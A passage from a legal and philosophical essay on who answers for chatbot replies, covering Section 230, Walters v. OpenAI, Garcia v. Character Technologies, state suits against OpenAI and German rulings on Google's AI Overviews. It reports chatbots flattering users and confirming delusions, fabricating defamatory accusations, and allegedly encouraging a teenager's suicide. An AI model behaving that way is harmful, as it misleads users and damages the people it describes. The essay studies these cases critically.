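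In the 1990s, two courts in New York applied the scale to online services. CompuServe ran forums and did not review what people posted there. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared the company to a library and treated it as a distributor, so CompuServe was not liable for a post it had not known about. Its competitor Prodigy screened messages and advertised itself as suitable for families. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state judge held that this screening made Prodigy a publisher, with the same responsibilities as a newspaper. A service was therefore safer removing nothing than trying to remove offensive posts, because screening could make it liable for all the posts it missed.

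Congress reacted within nine months by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its main provision, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it, so a service has no protection for words it helped to create.

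The statute does not mention distributors. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man sued the company for being slow to remove defamatory messages from an unidentified user. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 ruled out a distributor's liability as well as a publisher's. This meant that a service was not liable for leaving a post online, even after learning that it was defamatory. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, notes that hundreds of courts adopted this reading, although it was not the only one possible.

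Matey thinks *Zeran* was wrong, because Congress meant to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and had no reason to abolish the rule for bookshops as well. On his reading, a feed company is not liable merely for hosting a clip. But if it knows the clip is harming people and keeps hosting or recommending it, Section 230 does not stop those people from suing. This is close to the ordinary moral view that a shopkeeper who learns a product is dangerous should stop selling it.

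### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

*Anderson* concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after imitating a video of a "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Her mother alleged that the company knew other children had died in the same way. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit reversed much of that decision.

Shwartz, who wrote the main opinion, relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). There, the Supreme Court described a feed that a platform compiles by its own standards as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's expression, it is not information someone else provided, so Section 230 does not cover it. She limited this reasoning to videos that TikTok promoted without a specific request from the user. If Nylah had found the video by searching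 for it, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's videos.

Other courts have disagreed. *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (Keenan, 2025) arose from the murder of nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. One victim's daughter alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer by showing him racist posts. The Fourth Circuit dismissed her claims under Section 230. It compared Facebook to a newspaper editor, who is still a publisher when he puts the stories most likely to sell the paper on the front page. It added that she had not plausibly connected the killer's use of Facebook with his crime, since she had not alleged, for example, how much time he spent there.

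A New York appeals court reached a similar result in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025), a lawsuit over the 2022 shooting in which a gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority feared that the reasoning in *Anderson* would make platforms that recommend posts liable for every defamatory statement their users made. It also argued that the platforms were in a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position, because even if *Anderson* were right, the First Amendment would protect the recommendations as the platforms' own speech and the plaintiffs would still lose.

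This argument proves less than it seems to, because companies can be liable for some of their own speech. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of stories, for example, but people whom the newspaper defames can still sue it. A court would still have to ask what kind of harm the recommendation did and whether the law allows a claim for it. In *Patterson*, the plaintiffs had conceded that the Constitution protected the racist posts themselves, which made their case harder to win than one about a false statement of fact.

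*Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, by the law professor Goldman, praises the majority's defence of free speech, but two of the five judges dissented. The case then went to New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July 2026 (*Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). In April 2026, judges on another New York appeals court seemed sceptical of free-speech defences when they heard the state's claim that TikTok addicts children. One asked TikTok's lawyer, "Does the First Amendment protect human beings or artificial intelligence?" (Bloomberg Law, *NY Judges Doubt ‘Faceless’ TikTok Algorithm Is Protected Speech*, 2026).

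Even where *Anderson* applies, a feed company is not a speaker in the sense the assurance view requires. Nylah's mother argued that the feed told users the videos would interest them, which is a different claim from the ones the videos make. A company that recommends a clip about smart meters has therefore not assured the woman that hers causes headaches. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, accepts the outcome of the case but not the court's reasoning. A company could be responsible for the design of its feed whether or not the feed is speech.

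Judge Allison Rushing's partial dissent in the Fourth Circuit case *M.P.* is more relevant to chatbots. She agreed that Section 230 protects Facebook when it arranges other people's posts. But she argued that the words "Groups You Should Join", the name of a Facebook feature, are Facebook's own message to the user, even though the recommendations are based on what users do online. The majority expressed no opinion on this because the plaintiff had not alleged that the killer ever saw the words.

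### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's reply?

By Rushing's reasoning, "Yes, your suspicion makes sense" is even more clearly the company's own message than "Groups You Should Join". Facebook's words pointed to a group that other people had created, whereas the chatbot composed the whole reply. This is the main reason many lawyers think Section 230 does not cover generated text. A company that trains and runs a model seems responsible, at least in part, for creating what the model produces. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI that composes poetry or polemics does more than select and digest other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said that it does not protect generative AI.

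The contrary argument is that a chatbot only reworks texts written by other people, following the user's instructions. Courts have also protected services that alter content automatically. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), for example, the Sixth Circuit held that Google kept its immunity when its software removed spaces and changed the font in a search result. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library, as Farrell and colleagues do, might see its replies as a more elaborate form of this kind of alteration.

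The strength of this argument depends on the reply. If the woman asks what the leaflet says and the chatbot quotes it accurately, the words still belong to the campaign group. A faithful summary is a harder case. The argument is weakest when the chatbot agrees with her. She provided the suspicion, but neither she nor anyone whose writing was in the training data provided the judgement that it made sense. The search exception in *Anderson* does not help the company much either, because although the chatbot responded to a specific request, it did not retrieve someone else's verdict on her meter.

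The two best-known American rulings on chatbots left this question open, because neither turned on Section 230.

### Mark Walters and the journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. According to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement.

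The court gave three reasons, any of which would have been enough. First, nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have taken the reply as fact, because he knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it had acted with the "actual malice" that public figures must prove, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

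Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher would have done and that OpenAI had failed to do it, but he offered no such evidence.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak. He points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, no claim of this kind will succeed. He also worries about judging OpenAI's care by industry practice, since the company is so large that it more or less sets that standard itself.

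The woman differs from Riehl in ways that would matter to a court. He doubted the reply almost at once and found within 90 minutes that it was false, while she believed hers and acted on it. The warning he saw was about invented facts, which he had encountered before. The notice on her screen did not mention that chatbots tend to agree with their users. She could also offer better evidence of carelessness than Walters did, because researchers have since published tests for sycophancy and OpenAI has committed to running such tests before release. If a company skipped them, she could point to a precaution that a careful developer would have taken.

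She could not sue for defamation, however, because the chatbot said nothing false about her. Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, while the assurance view concerns the person it is made to, who in Walters's case was Riehl. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the story, he might have felt misled, but the defamation claim would still have belonged to Walters.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

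Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or famous characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls her suit the first wrongful death case against a chatbot company. Garcia alleged that the app had made her son dependent on it and that, shortly before his death, a character had encouraged him to "come home" to it.

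The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit because users had a right to receive what its chatbots produced.

Conway's ruling of May 2025 is narrower than many reports of it. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that it was not speech, although Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) quotes Garcia's lawyer calling the decision the first to say so about AI chat. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained what made the chatbots similar. She wanted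 to know whether the output was expressive, and cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt, in *Moody*, that a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model.

She therefore left the question open for later in the case. But she decided that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, if the output turned out to be speech. In a footnote, she added that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

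Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds Conway's doubt baffling, because words strung together are speech by definition. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. The defendants avoided that question by relying on the listeners' rights, which left them free to deny in a later defamation case that they had published anything. Goldman thinks this approach also gave up some of their best arguments.

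FIRE, which asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal of her ruling, argues that the speakers are the developers, who express themselves through their choices in training a model, and the users, who do so through their prompts. It treats the output as a collaboration between them, so its argument doesn't depend on the chatbot having rights. FIRE also warns that if generated text is not speech, the Constitution would not limit the government's control over what chatbots tell people.

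This warning applies whether or not chatbots can assert anything. A government that ordered chatbots to praise its policies would be interfering with what citizens can learn, even if nobody is speaking when a chatbot replies. The listeners' interest is therefore a better basis for protection than the developer's. The engineers had never considered the woman's meter and might have disagreed with the chatbot if they had, so it is hard to see "Yes, your suspicion makes sense" as their expression.

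FIRE's argument also weakens the companies' defense under Section 230. If a developer expresses itself through its chatbot's output, it is at least partly responsible for creating that output, so it can hardly claim that someone else provided it. In 2024, Justice Clarence Thomas complained that platforms accept full responsibility for their websites when it brings constitutional protection, but disclaim it when it could make them liable. A chatbot company that claimed both protections for the same output would invite the same complaint.

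### Mushrooms, charts and chatbots

The rest of Conway's ruling concerned products. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable when a defective product hurts someone even if it took reasonable care, whereas in a negligence claim the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless. The question of whether strict liability can apply to words predates chatbots.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they used the book to pick wild mushrooms to eat. Both had become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that a book's ideas and expression are not a product, although its paper and binding are, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges feared that authors would hesitate to share ideas if any mistake could make them liable without fault.

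The same court had treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for pilots approaching Las Vegas contained two drawings of the same size, one covering fifteen miles and the other three. The written figures were correct, but the court upheld a finding that the chart was defective, because pilots rely on the picture. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the manufacturer was liable even though its chart accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They also mentioned, without deciding the point, that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

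A chatbot's reply about headaches resembles both the mushroom book and the chart in some ways. It is prose that the woman can read critically, like the book's entry on a poisonous mushroom. But the book's writer never saw what his readers had picked, whereas she described her own case and got an answer to it, much as a pilot consults a chart for the airport ahead. People also use charts because they have no time to work out the route themselves. If a company offers its chatbot to be relied on in the same way, comparing it to a compass becomes more plausible.

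*Brocklesby* is also relevant to the argument that a chatbot merely repeats what others wrote. The manufacturer did not invent the dangerous procedure, but it turned the government's text into a chart that pilots would follow at a glance. A chatbot company changes its material far more, because it turns millions of documents into one confident answer.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms that the developers had given the characters. She cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver could sue over the design of Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver, because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

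This distinction explains why plaintiffs now plead defective design. A claim about the content of a post or a reply faces obstacles from *Winter*, the First Amendment and, for feeds, Section 230. Plaintiffs have a better chance of avoiding all three if they challenge how the company built its product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes how plaintiffs in the federal litigation over social media addiction challenged endless scrolling, notifications and missing parental controls rather than other users' posts. It treats *Garcia* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot. Courts do not always accept that such claims are about design. The plaintiffs in *M.P.* and *Patterson* also called the algorithm a defective product, but the judges found that the alleged defect lay in which posts it showed.

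Goldman considers the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. Human mannerisms illustrate his point, because a character displays them mainly through its words.

Sycophancy is a good test of this objection. A court that punished a company for a single "yes" would be judging the content of expression, but a tendency to say yes is a property of the model. A plaintiff could measure it by giving the chatbot the same facts twice, once with a suspicion that the meter is harmful and once with a suspicion that it is harmless. If the answer changes with the suspicion, the chatbot has a fault that an expert could demonstrate without taking a position on smart meters. The company could correct this fault without favouring any opinion, which should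 also reduce the worry about free speech.

The objection still applies when the plaintiff has to prove harm. The woman delayed seeing her doctor because of what the reply said, so a court would have to consider its content. Likewise, the Las Vegas chart misled pilots through what it appeared to show. Judges therefore can't completely separate design from content, but they can ask whether the company's fault lay in a general feature that it could have tested and changed.

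### The suits against OpenAI

The most serious suits against OpenAI concern belief reinforcement directly. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In December 2025, their estates sued OpenAI, hers in a California state court and his in a federal one. His estate alleges that over hundreds of hours, ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that his family was spying on him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

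OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because it resembled the mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that a ruling in one case might not resolve the other, because a chatbot could have encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing but not the suicide, and OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. He did not decide whether the allegations were true, whether the model was defective or whether OpenAI was liable.

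The states have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. They also allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia and delusions. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

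Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims. Four private suits followed the eight state suits on the same day, and many earlier private suits are proceeding together in California. Many of the states' allegations resemble those that Meta settled with state attorneys general over its social media platforms in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix call that settlement a landmark. It ended the dispute without a ruling on who was right, so it does not establish that a feed, let alone a chatbot, is a defective product.

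A court can decide a claim about advertising without deciding who speaks when a chatbot replies. OpenAI is certainly the speaker when it describes ChatGPT to the public, and the states allege that it falsely called the product trustworthy and reliable. Such a claim is the legal counterpart of the duty a company takes on when it invites trust. If the woman relied on the chatbot because the company had told her she could, her complaint is about a statement that people at the company wrote and approved.

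The allegation about engagement will be harder to prove. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann gave different results on whether sycophancy attracts users, and OpenAI soon withdrew its most notorious sycophantic update. Sycophancy could result from a plan to keep people using the product, or from a training method whose effects the company failed to check. A deliberate plan would be morally worse, although a product-defect claim might succeed in either case.

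### Liability without blame, and blame without liability

Legal and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Courts accept this partly because the manufacturer can spread the cost among its customers, not because it has behaved badly.

Section 230 has the opposite effect. Suppose a feed company learns that a clip is persuading people with headaches to avoid doctors, and keeps recommending it because it is popular. Under *Zeran* and *M.P.*, the company would probably be immune, but it would still have done wrong. Congress gave services this protection to help the internet grow and to avoid discouraging moderation. In *M.P.*, Keenan acknowledged widespread concern about the harm that social media may do, but left any change in the law to Congress. Feeds'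 greater legal protection is therefore poor evidence that feed companies deserve less blame than chatbot companies.

The rulings are more informative where judges had to explain why a company might owe a duty. Conway held that Character Technologies could owe its users a duty because, on the facts alleged, it had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. Voinea and colleagues base a company's moral duty on the same two conditions. This agreement gives their view some support, but less than two independent judgements would, because philosophers and judges both draw on common ideas about carelessness.

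None of these rulings settles whether a careless answer alone gives a chatbot's user a complaint. If the woman had kept her appointment with the doctor, she would have suffered no loss and, like Walters, would probably have lost in court. On the assurance view, she would still have been wronged. American law recognises that doctors and lawyers owe special duties to people who seek their advice, but Conway based the duty in her ruling on risk and control, not on such a relationship.

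The same chatbot can also fall into different legal categories in different countries. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website, and German judges have treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements.

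## The Munich judgment on Google's AI answers

The German ruling on Google allows a close comparison between a medium and a composed answer, because Google displayed both for the same search. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop followed by *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. It began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, another search produced a similar text that began, "Yes, there are indications of scams". Both texts described how the alleged scam worked and advised readers what to do about it.

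The overviews included claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and billed them after telephone calls that never took place. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which their lawyers filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the accusations. Each violation can cost the company up to €250,000.

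When someone typed in the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam". A person who had suspected nothing could therefore get the idea from one Google feature and have it confirmed by another. The woman with the headaches at least thought of her meter herself, but someone who only clicked on a suggestion can hardly be blamed for asking a leading question.

### Direct and indirect liability

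In German law, the victim of an infringement can demand that it stop, whether or not the person responsible was at fault. A direct interferer causes the infringement by their own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to it, for instance by supporting another person's conduct, although they could lawfully have prevented it. If a man pins a false accusation to a shop's noticeboard, he is a direct interferer and the shopkeeper may be an indirect one.

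A search engine is an indirect interferer if it only helps people find other people's content, and a direct one if it adopts the content as its own. According to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a company adopts content when, from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, it has visibly taken responsibility for it. On the assurance view, a teller takes on a similar responsibility. But the German test depends on how a user would see the company's role, not on what the speaker intended, so a court can apply it to a machine's output without deciding whether the machine has intentions.

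The Munich court treated the overview more strictly than the Federal Court of Justice had treated two other Google features. In 2013, the Federal Court held that autocomplete suggestions are Google's own, because its program forms them from users' searches, but that Google normally has to act only once it knows of a possible infringement. In 2018, it held that a search engine need not check pages before linking to them, because nobody could find their way through the amount of data on the internet without search engines, and a general duty to check would threaten their existence.

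| What Google displays | Whose content it is | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Other people's | After specific notice of an obvious infringement |
| Autocomplete suggestions | Google's | Once it knows of a possible infringement |
| AI Overview, according to the Munich court | Google's | After a complaint at the latest, even if the infringement is not obvious |

The 2013 ruling was harder to distinguish because autocomplete, like the overview, is Google's own product. The judges pointed out that an overview formulates an answer rather than a question. Suggesting "scam" as a search term prompts a user to check whether the publisher is dishonest, whereas the overview stated that it was.

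### Why the answer was Google's own

The court treated the overview differently from a list of links partly because of its wording and structure. The overview opened with "Yes", which already went beyond presenting links, then arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. The court also reasoned that Google had to answer for the result because it had introduced the model and alone could influence its algorithms.

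The judges gave most weight to the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publisher with the other companies or reported that it kept switching between their names, so Google could not have been passing on someone else's accusation.

The remaining ground was that victims could be left without recourse. The publisher could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about it. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could stay online, and nobody would be held responsible. Philosophers worry about such responsibility gaps, but a gap alone does not show who should be held responsible. When lightning burns down a barn, the farmer's loss doesn't make anyone responsible. The judges avoided inferring Google's responsibility from the gap, because they had already attributed the overview to Google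 on other grounds. They used the gap only as a further reason not to give Google the privilege that search engines have.

The court found that neither of the two assumptions behind that privilege holds for AI Overviews. People can use the internet without overviews, since the links already help them find things. And while a search engine cannot easily investigate what strangers have written, Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice.

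Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, questions whether a text should count as the search company's own merely because software has synthesised it in natural language. Search engines have always processed other people's content automatically. This is a fair objection to relying on wording alone, since a machine translation also puts a web page into new words. But it doesn't help Google when its answer makes accusations that appear on no web page.

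### The reader who does not check

Google also argued that users could check the links and know not to blindly trust AI-generated information. In response, the court cited the "front-page reader" of German press law, who reads only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete claim, the newspaper is liable for it even if the article inside would have corrected the reader's impression. The judges found that the overview was complete in the same way and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to open every link anyway.

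The American judge in *Walters*, by contrast, gave considerable weight to ChatGPT's warnings and to what one journalist knew about its mistakes. A chatbot company could try to distinguish the Munich case by citing its standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The point about usefulness would still count against the company, because if it offers answers to save people research, it has weak grounds for blaming them when they don't do any.

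### An opinion that nobody holds

German law protects opinions even when they are unfounded. The court classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed fact and evaluation inseparably. Google still lost, mainly because the opinion relied on a nonexistent connection with other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction. They regarded AI search primarily as a business activity.

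The court therefore attributed the statement to Google while accepting that it did not express anyone's conviction. This matches Nickel's distinction between producing words and being responsible for them. Google is liable as a speaker but has less freedom than a speaker normally would. This is less unfair than it may seem, because freedom of opinion mainly protects people who have opinions, and the injunction does not stop anyone at Google from forming and defending a view of the publisher.

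### Where the publishers lost

The publishers failed on two points. The overview said they worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not think this damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The publishers also wanted to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained this claim, although readers might have inferred it. A German court can forbid an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are bound to infer it, because speakers would otherwise have to anticipate and reject every possible conclusion.

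A chatbot company could make the same argument about "Yes, your suspicion makes sense". The sentence doesn't quite state that the meter causes headaches, and the woman drew that conclusion herself. But the reason for the rule is weaker in her case. An article's author cannot guess what thousands of strangers will conclude, whereas the woman had just told the chatbot which conclusion she was inclined to draw.

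The ruling is preliminary and no higher court has confirmed it. Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A day later, Tech Times reported that the company would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

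### Other German courts

Three earlier rulings point in a similar direction. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees them as converging with the Munich judgment, although they apply different laws:

- In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons challenged an AI Overview about a medical procedure. The court held in September 2025 that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct competition. It dismissed the case because the text, read as a whole, was not false.
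- In Hamburg, also in September 2025, a court applied personality rights, which protect a person's or company's reputation, to something a chatbot had made up.
- In Hamm, a higher regional court based a parallel duty on unfair-competition law on 12 May 2026. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore consider the issue before any dispute over AI Overviews reaches it from Munich.

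The Hamburg case comes closest to the woman's situation in one respect, because it concerned a chatbot rather than a search summary. But like the Munich case, it was about the reputation of whoever the AI had described.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a complaint against Google over AI texts that named cheaper "scent twins" of branded perfumes. The court held that Google was not using the brands in its own advertising, because users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the two rulings are compatible. The perfume texts stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to a source, while the Munich overview added accusations and advice. The legal questions also differed, since a company can make a statement about a perfume without advertising it.

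On 24 September, a regional court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that composes longer answers (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). A doctor had found that searches for his name with the word for "suspension" produced an answer that attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He told Google, which declined to act. The court issued an interim order against the company and observed that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put his objections to its own AI.

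This test is risky to recommend because a sycophantic model might accept the doctor's objections whether or not they were true. Someone with a real conviction could get the same concession. Google would need to compare the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, rather than just check whether the model backs down.

### What carries over to the user

The judges relied on who had composed the overview, who controlled the model and what the text affirmed, none of which requires a conversation. The overview gave readers advice, as a leaflet does, but the court treated that advice as a sign that Google had produced its own text, not as the source of a duty to the reader. A newspaper that had printed the same accusations would also have been liable. The judgment therefore supports a moral distinction between composing a claim and passing one on, which is different from the distinction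 between a conversation partner and a medium.

Even that support needs care, because Google's links and its overview differed in content as well as in form. The false connection with other companies appeared only in the overview, but a few of the other accusations allow a better comparison. Customers had complained on review sites about poor service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. According to the overview, the publisher failed to unlock paid content and could not be reached by telephone. Google said it had only passed on what others wrote, but the court held that it had adopted the claims by formulating them itself. This seems right morally too, because a reader can allow for an angry reviewer who writes "I couldn't get through", whereas the overview presented customers' experiences as established fact.

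The injunction does not establish how much blame Google deserves, because German courts grant injunctions without proof of fault. The strongest reason to blame Google is that the publisher's complaint gave it a specific warning, which it had the means to check, yet a similar text appeared eight days later.

The judgment is less helpful to the person who searched, because personality rights, like American defamation law, protect whoever a statement is about rather than the person who believes it. If she cancelled a magazine subscription because of the overview, Google had misled her, but the court had no reason to consider what Google owed her.

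The front-page reader is the only part of the reasoning that describes someone in her position. If users generally have no reason to check a complete and confident answer, she was not careless just for believing one. But the doctrine exists to protect people from damaging headlines, so it may excuse readers more readily than a moral judgement should. Failing to check a claim about a magazine publisher is also easier to excuse than failing to check one about your own health.

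She is also worse placed than the publisher to get a mistake corrected. The publisher knew the accusations were false and could show Google why. The woman believes the chatbot's reply, and probably nobody else has seen it. If the company's duty to check began only when someone complained, it would rarely begin in time to help her.

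## What each view asks of model design

The woman with the headaches would gain more from a chatbot that doesn't confirm false suspicions than from a right to complain about one that does. How to build the better chatbot depends partly on whether it has a speaker's duties, is an instrument, or is a product its maker has to answer for. Under each view, it would give a different reply in place of "Yes, your suspicion makes sense."

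### A chatbot that objects

A speaker should assert only what they have grounds for, and should not let a false premise pass in silence. By that standard, the chatbot might have replied:

> "No, I don't think it's the meter. Its radio signal is far too weak to give you a headache, so the timing is probably a coincidence. Did anything else change that week, such as your glasses or your boiler? If the headaches ease when you leave the house, the cause could be carbon monoxide, and you should go outside and ring the gas emergency line. Otherwise, I'd see a doctor if they continue."

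The reply starts with "No" because she asked a direct question. It includes "probably" because the chatbot has not examined her and cannot rule out every other explanation. It also includes a question about other changes because some, such as a new boiler, should change the answer.

The chatbot's choice is harder when she asks for help getting rid of "the meter that's giving me headaches". It could draft a letter to her supplier and tell her in one sentence that removing the meter is unlikely to help, so that it doesn't seem to accept her diagnosis. If she still wants the meter gone, the chatbot need not repeat the objection in every message. It should object again if the stakes rise, for instance if she says she has cancelled her doctor's appointment.

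### A chatbot that looks like an instrument

If nobody is speaking, the reply should not sound as if somebody is. It might look like this:

> "Controlled studies have found no link between smart meters and headaches (links to three studies). Radio exposure from a meter is far below safety limits (link to measurements). Common causes of new headaches include poor sleep, eye strain, stress and medication. Headaches that ease away from home can be a sign of carbon monoxide, which is urgent. The error rate for questions that name a suspected cause is 21 per cent."

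This reply contains no sympathy and no verdict on her suspicion. Anyone who asked about meters and headaches would get the same text, whatever they hoped to hear.

The error rate is invented, but it shows why a single figure for the whole product would mislead her. Suppose a fifth of people who ask about symptoms name a suspected cause, and half of them are mistaken. The chatbot wrongly agrees with 40 per cent of the mistaken users and makes a serious error in 2 per cent of its other answers. Its overall error rate is

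0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8 per cent

Among users who name a cause, the rate is

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 21 per cent

A notice that gave only the overall figure would be accurate, but it would reassure the people with most reason to be wary.

The links also change what the chatbot owes her. On Hinchman's account, a speaker who tells someone to check a book rather than take the speaker's word is no longer inviting trust. Supporters of the instrument view would welcome that. Someone who thinks the chatbot has a speaker's duties could object that it is avoiding a commitment she needs, since she may not be able to judge three studies of radio exposure herself.

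### A company that tests and intervenes

If the companies are responsible whatever a chatbot is, it matters less whether the reply contains the word "I". What matters is the harm the company can foresee, which here is mainly that she puts off seeing a doctor:

> "There is no good evidence that smart meters cause headaches, so please don't put off seeing a doctor because you suspect the meter. Get help at once if a headache is sudden and severe. If your headaches ease when you leave the house, go outside and ring the gas emergency line, because the cause could be carbon monoxide."

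The company could work out this advice with doctors and train the model to give it whenever someone blames a meter for their symptoms. She would not see most of the company's other work.

Before release, the company would test whether the model's answers changed with the user's suspicion. It would need a lot of questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that wrongful agreement had risen from 70 to 75 per cent, by the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need about

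7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

questions for each version of the model. A rise that small would still mislead another 50,000 people for every million who asked about a mistaken suspicion. The test also has a loophole, because a chatbot that answers everything vaguely will pass. The company would have to check separately that the answers were useful.

After release, it would look for harmful patterns. If she asked about the meter four evenings in a row, the chatbot could ask whether she had managed to see a doctor. She might find this considerate, or be alarmed that the product was tracking her worries.

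### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI used this kind of control when it began to withdraw a GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. OpenAI said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

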